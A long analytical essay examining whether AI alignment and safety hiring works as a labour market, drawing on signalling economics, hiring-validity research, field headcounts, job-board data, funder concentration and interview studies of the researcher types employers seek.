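# Is there a labour market for AI alignment work, and can competence in it be measured?

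## What makes a labour market, and what it means to measure competence

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment work is research and engineering on that problem, including training methods that reward honest answers, ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors, and studies of what goes on inside a model. It is one part of AI safety work, which aims to reduce harm from AI and also includes governance, security, evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), operations and grantmaking. People outside the field often treat the two as the same. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, named only a handful of groups that in their view work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, and placed most of the field in testing, risk assessment, policy and similar work.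 One reply put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. Other replies disputed this distinction and asked why it should exclude making today's models more honest, which the definition above includes.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a survey of posts and documents about hiring needs, finds that employers in the field report a shortage, above all of senior researchers who could mentor juniors. Yet thousands of people apply. In most occupations, one would expect pay to rise, people to train and jobs to fill. That expectation assumes that hiring behaves like a labour market, and there are five checks for whether it does.

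- There are several independent buyers. More than one employer wants the work, and they decide separately. Ten organisations that live on one funder's grants are closer to one buyer than to ten.
- There are many sellers, enough that one person's refusal does not leave a post unfillable.
- There are open vacancies: posts with money behind them, which a stranger can apply for and win.
- Pay responds to scarcity. When suitable people are hard to find, employers offer more, and the higher pay draws others in.
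- Both sides trust the available information about quality. Employers can tell strong candidates from weak ones to some degree before hiring, and candidates believe in the method enough to put effort into doing well by it.

All five are matters of degree, and a field can pass some while failing others.

### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed a market in which sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. His example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But the buyer sees only the price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering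 the price does not help, because the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to the buyer, so nobody trades.

The problem Akerlof described with cars can also arise when hiring researchers. An employer who cannot tell candidates apart offers pay that suits the average one, so the strongest go elsewhere and the average falls. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, licences and degrees as institutions that counteract this. An untrained worker may have real talent, he wrote, but somebody credible has to certify it before a company can risk using it. Where no such certifier exists, people rely on personal acquaintance. Village moneylenders in India, for example, lent to borrowers they knew, and a middleman who tried to undercut them by lending to strangers was likely to attract the bad risks.

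However, the collapse depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. Akerlof also showed that trade continues when both sides share the same rough estimate of quality. People new to alignment research may have little idea how good they will be at it. To the extent that they don't know, employers keep hiring at a wage that fits the average candidate, and the market survives but matches people to jobs poorly.

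Candidates who do know their own ability can try to prove it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before finding out what the person can do. A candidate can signal ability by spending time or money on something visible, such as a degree, but the signal only distinguishes able candidates if they can acquire it with less time or money than the rest.

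Spence's worked example has two groups of workers. A weaker worker produces 1 for the employer and a stronger one produces 2. Education to level *y* costs the weaker worker *y* and the stronger one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold level of education and 1 to everybody else. If the threshold is 1.5, a weaker worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, so they skip it and take 1. A stronger worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, so they study. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same result. The employer's belief that workers who reach the threshold are the stronger ones is always right, even though education teaches nobody anything in this example. If reaching the threshold cost both groups 0.5, everyone would do it and the employer couldn't use education to tell them apart.

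### Few traders, or a single buyer

A thin market has so few trades that no going rate forms. Suppose three organisations each want someone to lead a team on a narrow research topic this year, but only five people in the world have done such work, and four of them are happy where they are. At most one of the organisations hires someone. The salary depends on who was free and how badly one director wanted them, so the next employer can learn little from it. The two or three posts left unfilled are not a shortage in the way that ten thousand unfilled nursing posts are, and training fifty beginners would not fill them for years.

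A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer. Suppose each researcher is worth $190,000 a year to the only employer, and five candidates would accept $100,000, $120,000, $140,000, $160,000 and $180,000 respectively. The employer pays everyone the same, so two researchers cost $240,000. Hiring a third means paying all three $140,000, for a total of $420,000. That adds $180,000, just under the $190,000 the third is worth. Hiring a fourth would mean paying all four $160,000, for a total of $640,000. That would add $220,000, more than the fourth is worth, so the employer stops at three. Several employers competing for the same people would have bid pay up past $180,000 and hired all five.

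The single employer would gladly hire a fourth person at $140,000, because that person would bring in $50,000 more than the salary. It can complain in good faith that no fourth person applies. A reported shortage is therefore weak evidence unless we know what employers did about pay.

### Reliability, validity and the figures that express them

A skill signal is anything an employer can observe before hiring and takes as evidence of later performance, such as a degree, a reference or a test score. A signal is reliable to the extent that repeating the assessment gives the same result. For example, the marking of project proposals is reliable if two researchers who mark the same forty proposals rank them similarly. If their rankings have little in common, a proposal's mark depends mostly on who marked it.

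Predictive validity is how well a score taken before hiring predicts performance afterwards. Researchers usually report it as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the score and performance rise together in a perfect line. Measuring either one unreliably lowers the correlation. Suppose the true correlation between a skill and performance is 0.5, but supervisors' ratings of performance have a reliability of only 0.5. Even a perfect test of the skill would then have a correlation of only about 0.35 with those ratings (0.5 times the square root of 0.5). When the value of research becomes clear only after years, the ratings may well be less reliable than the test.

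Employers can expect only modest correlations between hiring measures and job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) re-examined decades of studies of hiring methods and lowered the accepted estimates of these correlations, mostly by 0.10 to 0.20. Its sequel for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the revised values with those Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The last column below converts each revised value into the chance that a candidate from the top half on the measure is also in the top half on the job, assuming that both follow a bell curve. If the measure and job performance were unrelated, that chance would be 50%.

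| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Top half on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for all) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (candidate does a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

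These are averages, and validity varies widely between settings. The revised estimate for structured interviews is 0.42, but the value falls below 0.18 in roughly one setting in ten. A small employer can't easily check how well a method works in its own case, because five hires are too few to distinguish a method with a validity of 0.4 from one with a validity of zero.

Some organisations instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted candidate scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is again no better than a coin toss. Suppose three accepted candidates scored 90, 70 and 60, and four rejected ones scored 80, 65, 50 and 40. There are twelve ways to pair an accepted candidate with a rejected one, and the accepted candidate has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

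An AUC calculated against acceptance decisions measures how well a score distinguishes accepted applicants from rejected ones, not how well it predicts later performance. If the selectors looked at the score when they decided, a high AUC partly reflects their use of it. Anyone reading an AUC for, say, the coding test at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, therefore needs to know which outcome it was calculated against.

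Studies can measure performance only among the people who were selected. Their test scores vary less than those of all applicants, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. This effect is called range restriction. If a firm takes the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among its recruits is 0.60 of the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that correcting for this raises the observed correlation by about two thirds, so 0.20 among recruits would mean a little over 0.3 among applicants.

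Researchers can easily correct too much. In many studies, they give a new test to existing staff whom the firm picked by some other method. That selection hardly narrows the spread of test scores, so the right correction is generally under 10%. About four fifths of the studies in the older summaries were of this type, but researchers had applied the large correction to them. Much of the difference between the two columns of estimates in the table comes from that mistake, and some of it from newer data.

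A weak correlation between test scores and performance among people already selected can mean that the test does not work, or that selection has hidden the fact that it does. Telling which requires knowing how those people were selected. Spence also pointed out that if people of a certain kind expect rejection and never apply, the employer gets no data about them, so a mistaken belief about them can last indefinitely.

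### Good measurement of the wrong thing

A timed coding test can be highly reliable, meaning that the same people score highest when it is given twice. It measures how quickly and accurately people write code. If the job depends on research taste, meaning the ability to choose questions and experiments that turn out to be worth doing, then the test ranks people accurately but not on the ability the employer needs. Spence made the general point in 1973 that the same characteristic can be informative for one type of job and not for another.

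The usual remedy, which Sackett and colleagues recommend, is to analyse the work carefully and have candidates do parts of it or describe what they did in comparable situations. Such job-specific measures are at the top of their ranking. But this assumes that employers agree on what the work is. In the replies to *PSA*, one commenter held that good alignment research now addresses narrow questions, such as whether monitoring a language model's written reasoning can catch it going wrong. Another defended theory, arguing that nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligent system. Employers who held those two views would set different work samples, and each would have reason to distrust the other's results.

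Even a test of the right skill can lose its value once candidates prepare for it. Sackett and colleagues see an advantage in work samples and knowledge tests that people can study for, because an employer can tell rejected candidates how to improve. This is an advantage as long as the skill rises with the score. If only the score rises, or if a new tool lets anyone produce what used to take ability and effort, the cost difference in Spence's example disappears.

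*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines how language models changed the value of cover letters on Freelancer.com, a platform for short online jobs, mostly in programming. Before the models were widely used, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring a letter took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once the models were widely used, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

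Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool that the platform introduced in April 2023. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from it. The correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 52%, whether or not a letter was written with the tool, because employers could not see which letters were. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score instead, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That may favour established workers over newcomers.

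Galdin and Silbert also simulated hiring with letters that carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes, and freelance coding is very different from a research post, but the mechanism does not depend on the occupation.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) extends the theory. When AI helps weaker candidates more than stronger ones, the stronger ones must produce far more impressive work to stand out, or else everyone submits much the same thing. In the model, evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, distinguishes between candidates using fewer resources, but an institution can supervise only so many trials.

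### Jobs, recognition and competence

People who discuss hiring in alignment often conflate three questions. One is whether jobs exist, which means counting funded positions open to applicants. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post from the early days of the AI safety organisation Apollo, estimated partway through a hiring round that many more candidates met a reasonable bar than Apollo could hire. The post uses this claimed shortage of positions to argue for founding more organisations, and it assumes that Apollo could tell who met the bar.

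Whether employers can recognise competent people is a separate question from whether jobs exist. There can be many jobs even when hiring is little better than random, and an employer with an excellent test may have no money to hire anyone. Evidence that employers can recognise competence would come from comparing people's scores before hiring with their performance afterwards, preferably including some people hired despite low scores.

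It is uncertain whether competence in alignment work is stable, meaning that people who do well on one project tend to do well on the next, with other mentors and other models. If it isn't, no test can predict performance. One commenter on *PSA* described theoretical alignment research as being in a slump. He said that five years earlier people had assumed human-level AI would need deep insight into the nature of intelligence, but that language models had reached it through computing power, data and trial and error. Another replied that at least one theoretical group has a clear plan for applying its methods to language models. If the first commenter is right, some of what made a person good at this work five years ago is no longer useful. Comparing the same researchers' results before and after the change would show how much of their ability carried over.

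## How many people, posts and paymasters there are

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count of people working in AI safety. It lists 67 active organisations that do technical research, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, and 49 that do governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, with another 500. McAleese's previous count, from 2022, found 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. On these figures the field has grown quickly, but its total of about 1,100 staff is still no more than that of one medium-sized company.

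The figures are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn staff and publications, along with the published research agendas of the large AI companies, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. His method can miss researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. A reader also listed some missing organisations, which McAleese said he had never come across. Another reader noticed that his estimates for past years were higher than in the earlier count, and calculated that the current count might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese answered that changes in his method explained part of the rise.

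His growth rates are less reliable than his totals. He assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so he counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early headcounts and makes growth look slower than it was. His fitted curves show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, while his totals for 2022 and 2025 imply annual growth of 26% and 71%. Comparing the totals probably overstates growth, because the 2025 list covers more organisations.

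There is no careful count for 2026. In a discussion under Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a reader extended McAleese's curve to about 1,400 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, replied that this was probably too low because the 2025 count had missed company staff and academics. Doubling the reader's estimate, in line with the largest correction above, gives 2,800.

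The field seems to have far fewer jobs than people training for it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026. Fellowships such as MATS are paid and last several months. The estimate probably adds up the intakes of all programmes, in which case anyone who does two fellowships in a year is counted twice. Some fellows may also have years of study left before they want a job.

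At McAleese's growth rates, a field of 1,100 people adds about 280 posts a year, or one for every seven to nine fellows. If the field has 2,800 people and grows by 30%, it adds 840 posts, or one for every two or three fellows. People who leave the field also free up posts, but nobody knows how many.

These figures are hard to reconcile with what programmes report about their former fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites figures that around 80% of fellows go on to work in the field, but warns that these may not hold for all programmes. If 80% of the 2026 fellows did so, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, more than McAleese counted in the whole field. Either the field is much larger than his count, or many fellows are counted more than once, or recent fellows find jobs in the field far less often than earlier ones did. Tracking one year's fellows by name would show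 which of these explanations is right.

### Vacancies

The best record of openings is the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The board listed an average of 63 AI-related posts a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Part of that growth may have come from 80,000 Hours' staff getting better at finding posts.

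*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers every AI safety and security post on the board from March 2023 to March 2026. Zurek also wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so the two sources are not independent. The posts average about 100 a month. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves around 120 a month since January 2025, if both analyses define an AI post in the same way.

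The posts came from 540 organisations. Zurek sorted fewer than half of them by type of employer, because many small companies were hard to classify. A post can have several skill labels, so the shares below overlap.

| Employer | Posts | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | 645, of which Anthropic 253 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
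| Public institutions | 386, of which the UK AI Security Institute 215 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The board listed more posts per year than McAleese found people in the whole field, probably because it covers a much wider range of work. Nearly half of the laboratory posts require information security skills, and someone who protects a company's servers from theft would not usually appear in a count of safety researchers. The number of posts that involve research is smaller. Anthropic advertised about 100 of these on the board in three years, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, advertised 117.

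An advertisement on the board doesn't always correspond to one job either. An employer may advertise the same job twice, or hire several people through one advertisement. Other jobs never appear on the board because employers fill them privately. Zurek expects this to be most common for senior and leadership jobs.

Most of the listed posts are for people with one to nine years of experience. 80,000 Hours found few for beginners or senior staff, although employers often told it that they would love to hire people with decades of experience. So a new graduate who finishes a fellowship can't apply for most of the hundred or so posts that appear each month, and an experienced manager may never see suitable posts.

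In July 2026 the board stopped listing senior and mid-career posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change, as 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains. This change will raise the share of AI posts even if no employer hires anyone extra, so comparisons with later totals need to allow for it.

The field clearly passes the first part of the check for open vacancies, because funded posts exist and strangers can apply for them. It is less certain that strangers can get these posts, because employers rely heavily on people they already know.

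### Pay

Published pay differs widely between employers. Of 623 open posts at AI companies in evaluation, model training, alignment and related work, only 34% listed a salary range, and the median range was $210,000 to $325,000. A summer 2026 notice from a non-profit, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, listed £93,000 to £109,000 in London for one post and £112,000 to £130,000 (roughly $150,000 to $170,000) for the person in charge of its candidate database. The jobs and cities differ, so the comparison is rough.

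Alignment is too small a field to set its own pay for technical staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States between 2010 and February 2026, or around 100,000 a year. The 80,000 Hours board lists a little over 1,000 a year worldwide. A good machine learning engineer can work in either market, so an alignment team has to pay nearly as much as other AI teams or rely on people who accept less because they care about the work.

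If pay responded to scarcity, it should be rising fastest in the jobs that employers find hardest to fill. None of these figures tracks pay for one job over several years, so they can't test this, but indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that operations posts are among the hardest to fill, and that technical posts typically pay better. It also finds that leaders of organisations often get little extra reward compared with technical researchers, despite taking on more risk and responsibility. Operations pay could still be rising from a low base. But an employer who has looked for a head of operations for a year and still offers less than a junior researcher earns could try offering more.

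### Who pays

In 2017, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure privately. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the article's author. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one foundation, Good Ventures.

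*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding for the field at "likely way over 50%". This excludes what AI companies and governments spend on their own staff. How much Coefficient's share matters to someone depends on how they earn their living, usually in one of three ways.

- A grant to an individual. The researcher proposes a project, receives money for a fixed period and then has to apply again. There is usually no manager and no promise of further work.
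- A job at a non-profit. This comes with a salary, colleagues and a manager. However, 80,000 Hours notes that most organisations on its job board live largely on grants, and that people might lose their jobs if a funder does not renew one. The non-profit chooses whom to hire, but its funders influence how many people it can hire.
- A job at an AI laboratory. The company pays from its revenue and its investors' money, so no grantmaker has to approve the post. In return, the company decides which safety work it wants.

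Government institutes also hire. An engineer who can test AI models for dangerous capabilities can therefore choose between several laboratories, at least one government institute and a number of non-profits, so that kind of work has several independent buyers. There are fewer for work that no company or government wants to pay for. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient also declines to fund whole groups of projects because of constraints on its own position. People with such projects have to turn to the remaining donors, who probably hold less than half of the money.

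Some of those donors take advice from Coefficient. Muehlhauser, a managing director there, writes that it advises dozens of other funders, some of which have billions to give. This helps donors who lack their own staff, but an applicant who approaches two funders may get the same judgement from both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead takes people on for a month or two to look into applications, and they direct millions of dollars.

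Philanthropic funding for AI safety could become less concentrated. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the two companies go public. Even a small part of that would exceed everything donors now give to AI safety, but the field would then depend on donors with a financial interest in AI companies.

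Few people decide where the money goes. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, made a quick estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats his figure. If they direct $1 billion in 2026, each handles $17 million to $33 million on average. Muehlhauser tells applicants to expect to handle more at Coefficient, over $30 million in the first year and plausibly over $100 million.

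The teams are growing. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient's technical team tripled over the same period. But both started small, and a funder that takes on many new people at once has few experienced staff to check the newcomers' decisions.

### How hundreds apply and posts stay empty

The number of applications is a poor guide to the number of people applying. Suppose 20 employers each advertise one post and each receives 300 applications. If every candidate applies for ten of the posts, those 6,000 applications come from only 600 people. AI tools that make applications easier to write will increase the number of applications without changing the number of candidates.

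Posts can also require a combination of qualities that few applicants have. Suppose 400 people apply to run the operations of a growing research group. One in ten has done such a job before, one in ten knows the field well, and one in four can move to the right city and accept the pay. If these are unrelated, the employer should expect one suitable candidate (400 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25). But people with long careers elsewhere are probably less likely to know the field, so there may be none.

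*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many openings for generalists, who run programmes, teams or organisations, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. Finance and legal staff can come from any industry, but programme managers and heads of operations usually need to know the field. Employers find that candidates for these roles are either committed to the mission but junior, or experienced but not committed. The evidence for this is mostly interviews and anecdotes from employers.

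Grantmaking at Coefficient, the largest funder, shows the same pattern. Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, and that in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. When it fails to hire someone, he says, the money that person would have directed usually stays unspent for another year.

One reader of his post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why the money should wait at all. He named five established organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons: some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and some it has not had time to look into. He added that most of the new staff on his team would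 work on strategy and on finding founders for new organisations, which takes longer than answering applications.

Another reader divided 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and wondered why 28 people per grantmaker was too many, since one grant often pays for a whole organisation. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio should instead count the people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such people there are. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of staff had held back its grants, but also that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. If so, more grantmakers would help mainly by finding or creating projects, as Muehlhauser says.

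It is also unclear how much experience Coefficient wants grantmakers to have. Alexander had understood from Hazell that they needed about six years. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four colleagues he had hired early in their careers. Hazell then explained that seniority was not required, but that senior people were scarcer because juniors need someone to manage them.

Applicants describe the same situation differently. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a freelance web designer's six months of trying to move into the field. She redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took a course, went to a conference and had two career advice calls. Advisers repeatedly told her that the field needed her skills, but she ended the six months with some promising leads and no paid contract. This is one case, and people who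 found work quickly have less reason to write about it. But several experienced people replied that they had had similar experiences. One suggested that the field may be selecting people who can afford months of uncertainty rather than those who would contribute most.

Another reply to Marais drew the economic conclusion. If demand for generalists were really so large, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and so the field must be short only of highly skilled ones. Ben West, who hires generalists, agreed in part and explained why it is hard to say so in an advertisement:

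- If he puts "senior" in the title, talented young people don't apply.
- If he asks for people who can do a certain task, he mostly measures their self-confidence.
- If he asks for people who have already done it, he excludes everyone who could learn.
- If he asks acquaintances for names, he gets good candidates but never hires from outside his circle.

Some applicants no longer believe what employers tell them. One who commented on Muehlhauser's post suspected that Coefficient had extended its deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, but he offered no evidence. He also argued that if even one qualified person applied and the employer left the post empty because of a vague lack of "fit", the employer was not short of people. That argument deserves an answer, but answering it would require knowing how many candidates met the stated requirements, and employers rarely publish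 that.

This bears on whether both sides trust the available information about quality. Candidates can't put effort into doing well if they don't know what counts. Marais somewhat reluctantly followed the advice to write publicly about AI safety, but West, who was hiring for that kind of job, thought the advice was usually wrong.

### Four explanations

People who discuss the shortage give four explanations for it, and each has some support.

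There may be too few people who can do the work. Coefficient has unfilled places, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. But this evidence depends on each organisation's own judgement of who is good enough, and places would also go unfilled if that judgement were too strict or poor.

There may be enough capable juniors but too few people to supervise them. Muehlhauser says his team can take on only so many early-career staff before it needs more managers, and research managers describe a similar shortage of mentors. The unfilled fellowship places are evidence against this explanation, unless the programmes had money and desks for more fellows but no mentor who wanted another one.

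There may be too little money. The early Apollo post that found more good candidates than jobs supports this explanation, and rejected applicants report being told there was no funding for them. This is hard to reconcile with Coefficient having more money than it can place. However, a non-profit can't use that money until one of a few dozen grantmakers has reviewed its application, so employers can lack funds because the funder has too few staff.

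Finally, employers may be bad at finding and recognising people. 80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of other organisations, and *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* reports that roughly half of the people who eventually got the jobs were never in its database. A specialist recruiter in this field therefore did not know about some suitable people, though this does not show that employers misjudged the candidates they did see.

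The explanations call for different remedies. More training helps if people are scarce, but if supervisors are scarce it only lengthens the queue for supervision. Each explanation also predicts something that employers could count.

| Explanation | What employers' records would show |
|---|---|
| Too few capable people | Rounds end with nobody above the standard, and the few who reach it have several offers |
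| Too few supervisors | Employers turn away people who reached the standard, then hire several juniors soon after each new manager arrives |
| Too little money | Employers turn away people who reached the standard, then hire them when a grant comes through |
| Poor recruiting | Rejected candidates later do as well elsewhere as the people hired, or two assessors disagree about who reached the standard |

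What is scarce probably differs between jobs. The evidence suggests a thin market for heads of operations and grantmakers, in which a few employers want a rare combination of experience and commitment and have not shown that they raised pay to get it. There are enough fellows that a general shortage of junior researchers seems unlikely, and a shortage of posts or supervisors is more likely.

Most of the missing figures would be easy to collect, because non-profits already have to explain their plans to Coefficient when they apply for funding. Coefficient could ask each of them how many candidates met the standard in its last hiring round, how many of those received an offer, how many declined and what the job paid. It could also publish the same figures for its own hiring rounds.

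## Hiring by personal reference, and fellowships as the way in

Employers in AI safety rarely publish figures from their hiring rounds, so most public evidence about how they choose people comes from interviews. MATS has conducted two sets. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

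MATS trains people for the kind of employer it interviewed, so it knows whom to ask, but it also benefits if employers say they need programmes like MATS. It chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. The 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously and the published report blends their views, so readers can't tell how many people held each one. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and he interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work.

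Managers may also hire different people from the ones they say they want in interviews. A manager might ask for independent thinkers and then choose the candidate who writes code fastest. Neither study compares the interview answers with actual hires.

### Three types of researcher

yams and colleagues sort the people whom employers look for into three types.

- Connectors link theory with experiments. They decide what is worth testing from their own ideas about how advanced AI would behave, and some of them start new lines of research. One example is Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of language models on human feedback. Newcomers of this type usually need a long time before they produce anything useful, because they first have to absorb many other people's ideas.
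- Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. The main example is Ethan Perez, known for his experimental work at Anthropic. Even an inexperienced Iterator can help a team that has more experiments planned than it can run.
- Amplifiers understand research well enough to be useful at it, but are best at managing people and projects or at explaining the work to others.

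On a team studying whether language models behave differently when they recognise a safety test, a Connector might work out what such behaviour would mean for all the tests that companies rely on, and propose a new way to detect it. An Iterator might run forty versions of the experiment in two weeks and drop the thirty-five that lead nowhere. An Amplifier would make sure that team members don't repeat each other's experiments. The types are only a rough guide, and experienced researchers often combine them.

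### Which types employers wanted

The employers in the 2024 interviews mostly wanted Iterators.

| Employer or field of work | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
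| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a large backlog of experiments. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea, and the founder wanted people to pursue that idea rather than bring their own. When an organisation reached about 20 staff, the founders could no longer manage everybody and began to look for Amplifiers. Funders of independent researchers had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within existing lines of research and fewer for new ones.

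Many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become Connectors, while few organisations wanted one without a strong record. This mismatch may partly explain why employers can receive many applications and still not find the person they need. MATS decided to admit more Iterators, who are easier to recognise, train and place.

Readers of the study raised two objections to the ranking. One was that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. An organisation built on one idea has no vacancy for somebody with a rival idea, even if the field badly needs it. The answers therefore describe the needs of the organisations that happen to exist.

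The other objection came from a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside language models. They said the team considered managers its most important hire and could not have produced its latest paper without research engineers. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a programme like MATS should still train more Iterators than managers. Both can be right, because a team with eight researchers and no manager may gain far more from one manager than from a ninth researcher, but it needs only one manager. The table ranks types largely by how many people employers would take, so it gives little indication of which single hire would help most.

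By the end of 2025, employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They thought AI would take over more of the daily work of running experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI coding tools than juniors were, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too, especially in governance.

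Some of this shift may come from a change in how "Connector" is defined. In 2024, it meant someone who links theory with experiments, while Teichman uses it for people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is a much rarer ability. In reply to a reader, he said that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 report held up, though he thought the three types were still useful. The people interviewed in 2024 also disagreed about what the field would need, so it is risky for a newcomer to plan several years of training around the latest forecast.

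BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI. Few candidates have five years of experience in the field, so the managers accepted a strong record on similar projects elsewhere, together with evidence that the candidate had thought seriously about AI risk.

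The organisations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they looked for people with motives beyond pay. Their lower salaries therefore cause some of the shortage they describe.

BlueDot ends its account by recommending its own free 30-hour course, which it says employers see as a strong signal of motivation. By Spence's argument, the signal only works if people with little motivation find 30 hours too long, which is doubtful if most applicants now take the course.

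### How a shortage of supervisors makes employers selective

Teichman proposes an explanation for why employers turn away so many promising people. It has five steps.

1. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the supervision suffers, even if there is money to hire more.
2. Organisations therefore prefer people who can work with little supervision from the start.
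3. They can't afford to be wrong about this, because a bad hire uses up supervision that somebody else needed.
4. Degrees, interviews and even publications tell them too little about how a person works without guidance. They rely instead on having worked with the candidate themselves, or on the word of a colleague they trust.
5. Newcomers have not worked with anyone the employer trusts. A fellowship gives them a mentor who watches them work for several months and can then recommend them.

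Scarce supervision should make employers stricter as well as slower. Suppose a good hire adds 10 units of useful work in a year and a bad one loses 10, mostly by taking up the supervisor's time. A candidate with a 60% chance of being good adds 2 units on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), so an employer with supervision to spare should hire them. But if the supervisor has only one place, the employer may do better to reject that candidate, who would probably have done well, and wait three months for somebody with an 85% chance. That person adds an average of 7 units a year, or 5.25 over the remaining nine months, compared with 2 from hiring the first candidate immediately.

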